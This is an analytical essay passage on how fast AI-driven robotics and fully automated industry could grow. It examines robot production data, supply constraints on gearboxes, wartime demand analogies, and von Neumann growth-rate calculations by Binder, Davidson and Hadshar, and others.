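He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if the first is about how long each project takes and the second is about how much work gets done overall. Every experiment takes some minimum time, and researchers must repeat some experiments several times to get them right, but thousands of unrelated projects can run at the same time.

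Amodei's figures for medicine roughly fit the formula for rounds. He assumes that a drug that works very well takes about a year from start to finish, and that there will be a few attempts. Three attempts in a row would take three years, well within his five to ten years. A drug that slows ageing doesn't fit, because its full effect takes decades to appear. Amodei recognises this and hopes that AI will develop animal, cell or computer models that predict the effect sooner. Those models would be surrogates and would need to be checked like any others.

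In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The tamoxifen trial supports her argument, since cleverer researchers would have waited just as long. Her argument is weaker when a trial is slow because the drug hardly works, since a better drug would speed up the trial.

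A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious. Amodei seems to assume AI will be only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, though perhaps a hundred times faster, and the commenter sees no argument for progress stopping there. In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people might imagine.

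This disagreement is largely about how many rounds of experiments a very intelligent system would need. Greater intelligence does not make a cell divide faster, but it could reduce 20 rounds to two. Amodei's evidence about CRISPR shows that people miss good ideas for decades. We can infer little from it about how many attempts a good idea needs before it works, and nobody has measured that for a system far more capable than any human. Until somebody does, anyone making an estimate should state how many rounds they assume and show the result for several values.

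### Experience curves

Manufacturers also learn from every unit they make. An experience curve describes the result as a steady fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. If x is the total number made so far, then

cost = first unit's cost × x^(−b)

and it takes 1/b doublings to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note collects values for several sectors. The last column converts them into the fall in cost per doubling.

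| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and computer chips are doublings of cumulative research spending, not of units produced, so the 0.2 for chips doesn't mean that they become 97% cheaper whenever factories double their total output. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, and use this range to project very short doubling times later on.

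#### Would superintelligence learn faster forever?

Those curves describe industries run by people. In the discussion under the note, a reader argued that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve the cost, because it would learn more from each experiment. A co-author replied that learning ten times as much per unit would have the same effect as having made ten times as many units, so costs would drop once, when AI took over, and then fall at the old rate.

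The table assumes that people halve the cost every three doublings, and compares this with a one-time tenfold gain in learning and with a permanently steeper curve that halves the cost every two doublings. The figures are percentages of the starting cost.

| Doublings of production | People | One-time gain | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46 | 100 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
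| 20 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The author objected to the steeper curve because it would require the AI's advantage to keep growing. In this example, the AI would have learned about 32 times as much per unit as people would after a thousandfold increase in production, and 1,000 times as much after a millionfold increase. He saw no reason why the advantage should grow like that.

The reader answered that such ratios do occur, since modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge and build it correctly the first time, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The reader added that people may also reach a point where they can't reduce the cost any further, while a more capable system continues to reduce it. The author accepted that this could happen but described it as the same curve continuing past the point where humans stop. He also conceded that AI might discover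 better ways to learn, much as people discovered the scientific method, and that such gains would look like a steeper curve if they arrived gradually.

The one-time gain is the safer assumption for a forecast because it doesn't require an advantage that grows without limit. The choice makes little difference at first. In the table, the steeper curve gives lower costs only after about seven doublings, when production has grown roughly a hundredfold. Until then, the size of the one-time gain matters more, and the tenfold figure was only an illustration.

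Both sides assume that learning depends on the number of units produced. In most historical data, production and calendar time rose together, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from producing more units and how much came from years of research and use. The difference becomes important if production speeds up. When the total number of robots doubles every year, only one in 32 is more than five years old. If a joint tends to crack after five years, the other 31 will have the same joint but be too young to show the fault.

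## How fast robot production could grow while people do the manual work

Until robots can build other robots in quantity, people will have to make them, and output will depend on human workers, existing factories and the supply of parts. In the Epoch AI study that also covers factory building times, Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow under those conditions. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, so their estimates don't account for superintelligent direction or for robots helping to build more robots.

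### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

The six-month doubling for humanoids is a weak guide to the future. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots could not yet do much useful work. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière treat this figure as far more speculative than their projections for other robots. They trust the quadruped trend more, because customers already use quadrupeds for inspection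 and security. The cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

Humanoid production has continued to grow almost as fast since the study came out. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year above 22,000. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same count for 2025 as Epoch AI, so with that total, output would have doubled about every seven months.

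Other counts differ widely. Research firms' totals for 2025 range from just over 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to 18,000 (IDC, cited in CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives both Counterpoint's figure and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Another Chinese industry body reported that China's shipments were above 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

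Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a humanoid. El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to counting its rival AgiBot's wheeled robots. This should affect growth rates less than totals, provided each firm uses the same definition each year. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). These counts also imply a doubling time of just over six months.

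Demand still comes mostly from buyers who don't need a robot to replace a worker. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but it may count a robot hired out for shows as commercial. Either way, sales to theme parks are a poor guide to how many robots factories would order once the robots could do the work.

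Manufacturers' forecasts deserve caution too. In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It shipped about 9,700 in the first half and about 4,600 in the third quarter, based on the 28.8% market share reported in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). To reach even the low end of its forecast, it would have to ship more than 25,000 in the last three months, unless the forecast includes robots that Counterpoint doesn't count.

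### What sudden demand has done to other industries

If robots became able to do most manual work, orders for them would jump. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. They compare annual multipliers, so 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

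| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
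| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They judge that demand shocks raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the largest and smallest values in the table. Leaving out rubber is reasonable, because its makers started from almost nothing and needed four years to build the industry, even with huge government funding. The drone figure is harder to interpret, because growth of 32% a year looks low beside the study's own account of workshops scaling up to more than two million drones a year.

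To apply the range to quadrupeds, start with the ten-month doubling time. Output that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which is 2.30 for T = 10. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 3.2 a year, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.1. The new doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln M months, where M is the new annual multiplier, so

- M = 3.2 gives 7.1 months
- M = 5.1 gives 5.1 months.

Denain and Rivière round this to between five and eight months.

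The same method gives a much bigger speedup for industries that now grow slowly. Output of robotic arms rises about 9% a year. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.4 gives 1.52, or growth of 52% a year, which cuts the doubling time from eight years to 20 months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots together, the study gives a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a shock multiplies the annual growth factor by the same amount however fast an industry was growing before, and six cases are too few to test it.

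Robots that could replace workers might attract far more money than any wartime order did. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, while a robot company would have to outbid other customers for factories and parts.

### The gearboxes

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Humanoids typically contain 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each kind of reducer by the number in a fairly simple humanoid.

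| Reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for load-bearing joints such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Existing suppliers could therefore support about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. If production doubled every seven months, it would reach that limit in the first half of 2028. In practice the shortage would start earlier, because the 500,000 figure is based on every reducer in the world going to humanoids, with none left for factory arms or other machines.

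Torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint angles would run short once production reached about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors would run short at about 4.5 million. Cameras would not limit production, since manufacturers make seven billion a year. According to the study, public data on several of these parts are poor, so the true limits are probably higher.

More dexterous hands would lower the limit. If a design used three times as many strain wave gears, the world's supply would be enough for only about 330,000 robots. Fingers also need much smaller gears than other joints do, and existing suppliers may not be able to make these in quantity. But simple grippers are often enough for work in warehouses and light factories, so a company short of small gears could sell robots with grippers first.

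Hands are already a practical problem for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the hands break and suppliers can't keep up. Elon Musk has also named a shortage of rare-earth magnets from China (*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*, 2026), which more reducer factories would not solve.

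Reducer makers can expand fairly easily because they work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. After a demand shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### Production in 2030

The study imagines that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year and quadrupeds at 500,000. By then, it assumes, humanoid output doubles only every nine months, which is a multiplier of 2.52 a year. With the wartime factors, three years of growth gives

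200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

or roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière then lower that range to allow for factories and parts. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed production.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
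|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drones respond faster because makers can start without purpose-built factories.

Reaching the "clearly achievable" range for humanoids doesn't require faster growth. Output that starts at 200,000 a year and keeps doubling every nine months reaches 3.2 million a year after three years. To reach 5 to 10 million in the same time, it would have to double every six to eight months, about the pace of 2026 but at a hundred times the scale.

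The starting point of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 looks reasonable so far. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about 64,000, which would still reach 200,000 in time if growth slowed to one doubling every ten months. Forecasters who don't assume a demand shock expect much lower production by 2030 than this scenario does. IDC (2026) predicts just over 510,000 humanoids a year, and Smart Analytics Global about half a million.

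Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. They base the floor space on Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon, which plans to make 10,000 robots a year in 70,000 square feet. They assume it will make 60% of that, but it currently makes 150 to 500 a year, so no humanoid factory has yet reached the output per square foot they assume.

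### Could car factories make a billion robots?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a much higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Factories make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If a robot weighs 80 kg and converted car factories produce half as many kilograms of robots as they did of cars, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

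Todd expects buyers for that many robots because they should become cheap. He assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase would bring the cost of a $100,000 humanoid down to about $10,000. Over three years of continuous work, that is about $0.40 an hour before maintenance and electricity.

However, weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, whereas a humanoid has many joints for its weight. A billion humanoids a year would need six billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current output. In the LessWrong discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd accepted that he should have allowed a factor of two for the extra processing. He also relayed a suggestion that the batteries would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

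The floor space data in Epoch AI's study suggests a larger correction. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and the study assumes about 0.09 for humanoids. At those rates, converting every car factory in the world would end car production and yield around 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure.

Todd's five-year timeline is also very fast by historical standards. Output would have to grow tenfold every year to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time. One reader proposed that rate by analogy with the early growth of American warplane production, but Todd replied that even wartime industry did not quite sustain it for five years. At the 2.8-fold annual growth of American fighter production, the same increase would take about 11 years. Todd notes that it would take 17 years if output doubled every year. He also suggests that superintelligent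 help might make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past, though that range is a guess.

Tesla has since begun converting car production lines to make robots. The last Model S and Model X cars left its Fremont plant in early May 2026, and on 21 October the company announced that Optimus production had begun on the new lines there (Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026)). Clearing out the old lines took 46 days. Musk now wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), but engineers still have to debug about 10,000 parts and processes. Infobae reports that Tesla blames the slow increase in production on the lack of a supply chain for humanoids.

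So far, this supports Todd's view that a car maker can free up a plant quickly. But his estimate also depends on suppliers converting, which seems to be slower. Tesla alone aims to make a million robots a year. The world's reducer makers could equip only about half that many if Optimus used the same gearboxes as the robot in Epoch AI's study.

### AI direction of human workers

Davidson and Hadshar, in the Forethought note, estimate how much AI could add in this phase by directing people. They multiply three gains:

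- about 2 times from more productive workers
- about 3 times from better-run organisations
- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output. They say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

#### More productive workers

Pay is part of the evidence. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. The top of that range is twice the bottom, but someone in the middle would gain only a third by reaching the top. Pay also varies with location, danger and bargaining power. For example, a labourer who moves to an expensive city may earn more for digging the same trench.

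Studies of output within a single firm are better evidence. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average, so someone three standard deviations above would produce 1.6 times. A similar study implies 1.9 times for a worker at that level. If performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good, and AI would have to bring the average worker up to that level. Advice could teach workers an expert's method, such as the order in which to fit the parts, but could not give them the expert's strength or stamina. Davidson and Hadshar round the gain up partly because AI might find better methods than any worker now uses.

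In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought note, a reader recounts David Manheim's objection that performance may not follow a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, the potential gain is larger. Todd answered that the studies he had seen mostly show normally distributed output. Manheim had already conceded that most of the jobs researchers measure leave no room for extreme differences. The same is true of most manual work, since nobody lays bricks fifty times as fast as a colleague. Twofold therefore seems a fair upper estimate of the gain from advice alone, and many jobs would gain less because a machine sets their pace.

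#### Better-run organisations

The most productive firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar base this on studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one. They chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment without advanced robots.

That adjustment is probably too small. Productive firms may also have newer machines, a better location or a product that sells for more, and an average firm can't get those by taking advice. They may also hire better workers, in which case multiplying the two gains counts part of the difference twice.

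An experiment in Indian textile mills gives a more direct measure. Economists arranged free management consulting for a random selection of large mills and compared them with similar mills that got far less help. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. An AI system that watches every machine all day could do much more than the consultants could. But the mills had been badly run, which left a lot to improve, and a 17% gain is far short of a threefold increase.

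#### More manual workers

Doubling the manual workforce doubles output only if the new workers have tools and materials. On an American building site that operates 40 hours a week, a second crew could use the same crane at night. But extra workers would add little output in a chip factory that already runs around the clock. Many office workers would also need training, and some would be unable or unwilling to do the work.

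These doubts greatly affect the total because the gains multiply. If AI direction achieved half of each improvement, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5 times. With a quarter of each, it would rise 2.3 times. Even the full tenfold increase would happen only once. Spread over three years, it would amount to output doubling every 11 months. After that, further growth would have to come from more equipment or better technology.

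Robot makers would benefit more from using machines better than from hiring extra workers. Making ten million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 factory staff, so labour for final assembly is not the main constraint. If AI direction helped gearbox makers get twice as many good gearboxes from their existing machines, the limit of 500,000 humanoids would rise to a million without new plants. AI could also help factories put the robots to work sooner. AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation running in a customer's factory, but only one to two weeks for each copy, and a shared AI system could make those lessons available to every other site at once.

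## How long fully automated industry would take to double itself

Once robots can do the manual work as well, growth can continue, because each new machine adds to the capacity for making more machines. The speed of growth depends on how much machine time it takes to make each new machine, including its steel and the building it stands in.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough calculations in an appendix to the Forethought note. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

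The first compares what factories own with what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The note prints billions instead of trillions and writes both of its formulas upside down, but its results match the correct versions.)

This estimate treats output as constant for two years. If new equipment began producing immediately, the stock would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wore out each year, the rate would fall to 0.38 and doubling would take 1.8 years, close to the two years given by the simple ratio.

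Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure. The ratio ignores wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. They treat the time needed to build a factory as a small correction. They also suppose that AI could run the equipment well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

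That last factor accounts for the whole drop from two years to one. It is far larger than the gains of roughly 20% in the Indian textile mills and the simulated chip factory. A far more capable AI might exceed those gains, but without that factor the estimate stays near two years.

The second calculation looks at how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done in each would earn $240,000. At a production cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in

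100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Two corrections lengthen the five-month doubling time. A manufacturer that spreads the cost of a factory over ten years charges a tenth of it to each year's robots. If the number of robots doubles every year, the manufacturer must charge the full cost of another factory to each year's robots, which makes that part of their cost ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require companies to build factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. With these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar get one to two years. They suggest office work might account for half the cost of a robot. If AI did that work almost for free, the doubling time would again be about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

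The paper's main text says that the initial doubling time might be on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes with an estimate of "a few years", citing solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have all doubled about every two years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The two calculations are too rough to distinguish between a doubling time of one year and one of three.

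### The von Neumann growth rate

A calculation for one factory or one robot leaves out its suppliers. A robot factory cannot keep doubling its output unless steelworks, power stations and toolmakers double theirs, and each of those needs the others' products. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

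Suppose an economy has one type of machine, which can either assemble more machines or make steel. Assembling a machine takes half a machine-year (the work of one machine for half a year) and one tonne of steel. A machine makes three tonnes of steel in a year, so the steel takes a third of a machine-year. Each new machine therefore costs

1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 machine-years

and the stock grows at 1/0.83, or 1.2 a year. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, the rate is 1.1 and the stock doubles in 7.6 months.

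Reaching that rate requires the right split between assembly and steelmaking. Out of 100 machines, 60 should assemble and 40 should make steel. The 60 can then assemble 120 new machines a year, and the 40 can make the 120 tonnes of steel those new machines require. If 90 machines assembled and 10 made steel, there would be enough steel for only 30 new machines a year.

Speeding up one job has a limited effect, as Amdahl's law suggests. If assembly became twice as fast, building a machine would still take 0.58 machine-years, and the growth rate would rise from 1.1 to 1.6 a year.

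For any number of industries, the calculation is

(I − A)x = (g + δ)Kx

where

- x lists the yearly output of every industry.
- A is a table of materials. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that industry j uses up to make one unit of its product.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. (I − A)x is therefore what remains of each good after the industries have supplied one another.
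- K is a table of equipment. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that industry j must have installed to make one unit a year.
- g is the growth rate.
- δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year.

In the equation, what remains of each good must equal the new equipment needed for growth plus the replacements for worn-out equipment. In the example, all the steel goes into machines, so the number of tonnes equals the number of machines. The row for machines then becomes 1 = (g + δ) × (1/2 + 1/3), so g + δ = 1.2, as before.

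With hundreds of industries, a computer calculates the growth rate and the mix of output together. In a connected economy, only one mix lets every industry produce something and grow at the same rate, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

### Binder's calculation for American industry

Binder solved this equation for the United States in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised on 9 May 2026 with more realistic assumptions about robots and computing. He assumes full automation and no other new technology.

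Binder takes the table of materials from the government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, and the table of equipment from official records of machinery and buildings. He adds roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants, which raise total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The machinery and building records distinguish only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each detailed industry the average for its group. He also replaces the single rate of wear, δ, with separate rates, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings.

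How quickly this capital can reproduce itself depends on its utilisation, so he calculates four cases. The growth rates below are per year.

| How plants run | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 14.9 months |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 11.6 months |
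| Round the clock, with normal stops ("emergency") | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 10.6 months |
| All 168 hours a week, without stopping | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 6.6 months |

His central figure, 0.788 a year, is the emergency case with robot and computing costs included. He expects an automated economy to fall between the emergency case and the 168-hour one, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people.

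The emergency case seems the safer guide because tools still wear out and equipment still has to cool. Nearly continuous use also creates long queues unless production is almost perfectly regular, and Binder's basic calculation leaves out waiting time. Harder use may wear machines out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 in the emergency case and 0.09 in the 168-hour case.

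All four rates are probably too high because the capital records value equipment after depreciation. A half-worn press counts for about half its price, even if it stamps as many parts as a new one. In an economy that doubled every year, most presses would be nearly new, and their owners would have paid full price for them. Fewer presses would need replacing each year, but that would offset only part of the extra cost.

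The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current utilisation for 18 wealthy countries, using a coarser set of 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American figure by this method. He found no reliable capital data for China, where most of the world's humanoid robots are made.

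#### What robots and computing add

Binder prices a humanoid at $30,000. If it works all 8,760 hours of the year, replacing human labor at $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work and pays for itself in six weeks. Even if it lasted only a year, it would cost about a ninth of the wages it replaced.

Six weeks is much shorter than the economy's doubling time because robots are a small part of what has to double. In the fastest-growing mix, robot production accounts for only 1.4% of output. Construction accounts for 19.5%, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery for 17.1%, compared with 1.1% today. Today's economy would need years to shift so much of its output.

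Computing costs are harder to estimate. Binder starts with a server containing eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. He uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server could replace about 130 office workers, since unlike them it runs all week. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would pay for itself in under three weeks.

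But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be a hundred times the central estimate. Binder's tenfold case doesn't reach that far, but his results fit a pattern in which 1/g rises in proportion to the cost of replacing labour. Extending that pattern to a hundredfold computing cost gives a doubling time of three years or more. Binder expects the cost of running AI at a given level of ability to keep falling, so this slow phase might be short.

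The tenfold case also covers robots much worse than those in the central case, whether each body costs $300,000 or $30,000 robots each do a tenth of the expected work. Even then, the economy doubles in 18 months at emergency utilisation.

#### Worsening ores

Miners generally dig the best deposits first, so a growing economy has to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the metal content of the ore, so it doubles if the content halves.

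Copper is the most serious case among the common metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much again. By then the next deposits would contain about 0.37% copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do now. If the economy grew tenfold, the next deposits would contain 0.15% copper, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne.

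Below about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out, because its atoms are bound inside ordinary rock. Extracting them is thought to take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, so aluminium would have to replace copper in most wiring before ore grades fell that low.

Binder tested how much worsening deposits would reduce the central growth rate of 0.788 a year.

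| Industry whose equipment needs rise | Twice as much | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 |

The metals have little effect because mining them uses so little of the economy's capital. Using realistic multiples for each metal, Binder estimates a total reduction of about 0.02, which adds roughly a week to the doubling time. This probably overstates the effect of the common metals, since it assumes nobody substitutes one material for another.

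Scarcer elements could cause more trouble for particular products. Strong motor magnets that have to withstand heat contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in unwanted metals. Magnets made without rare earths store only about a tenth as much energy, so robots would need heavier motors.

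Binder expects oil to be the only bulk resource that runs short, after the economy has grown roughly fourfold. Replacing it with other energy sources would slow growth more than declining ore quality would.

#### Consumption

The von Neumann rate assumes that all output goes into making more machines, with nothing left for people. In the example with one type of machine, suppose half the machines make goods for households instead. The other half can add 0.6 machines a year for every machine in the economy. After 10% wear, growth is 0.5 a year instead of 1.1. It falls by more than half because the same share of machines still wears out and needs replacing.

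Binder calculates that the American economy would double every 20 months if half of all output were reinvested. Consumption would double at the same rate, so people who waited would soon have more than if they had consumed everything at the start.

Economists have a standard formula for how much a patient planner would reinvest:

chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. With g at 0.788 and ρ at 0.02, the doubling time is 11 months if η = 1 and 22 months if η = 2. A planner who feared a war or other catastrophe would use a higher ρ and invest less.

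Although no planner runs the world economy, Binder thinks competition would push investment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years. This gives rival governments a strong incentive to reinvest, but the incentive is weaker where the owners of machines have no close rival or where voters want the benefits sooner.

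### Do other growth models agree?

Binder says his result is in line with earlier estimates, and it is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure. But this agreement is not independent evidence, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method, and Arnscheidt also worked on an earlier version of Binder's project.

Economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), a more independent comparison, uses a simple model in which computers become cheap enough to replace human workers. With cautious settings, the world economy grows 4.3% a year before the change and 45% a year afterwards. At the faster rate, it doubles in about 18 months. If human labour keeps a 5% share in production, perhaps because customers prefer a human waiter, the doubling time is 27 months. Hanson leaves out wear and assumes that new capital starts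 work immediately, and both simplifications shorten his doubling times.

Hanson's result is close to Binder's, but for a different reason. Growth in Hanson's model comes mainly from computer prices that halve every two years. He assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, so if computer prices and all other technology stood still, the long-run growth rate would be zero. Binder holds all technology fixed and still gets rapid growth from copying alone, because he assumes that twice as many factories, mines and machines produce twice as much.

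For the first several doublings, Binder's assumption seems more realistic. A second steelworks next to the first should make about as much steel, at least while there is ore and land for both. Even a fixed resource might matter little at first. In one version of the model in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), land and other natural resources account for 5% of production, so having a thousand times as many machines on the same land would reduce output per machine by only about 30%. In the very long run, though, growth in this model depends on new technology and settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so 1% progress a year would give about 20% growth a year.

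Trammell and Korinek describe the same basic mechanism as Binder. Once machines can fully replace workers, the growth rate depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year, what share of output people save and how fast machines wear out. They do not estimate the first of these, so their paper supports Binder's reasoning but not his figure of about a year.

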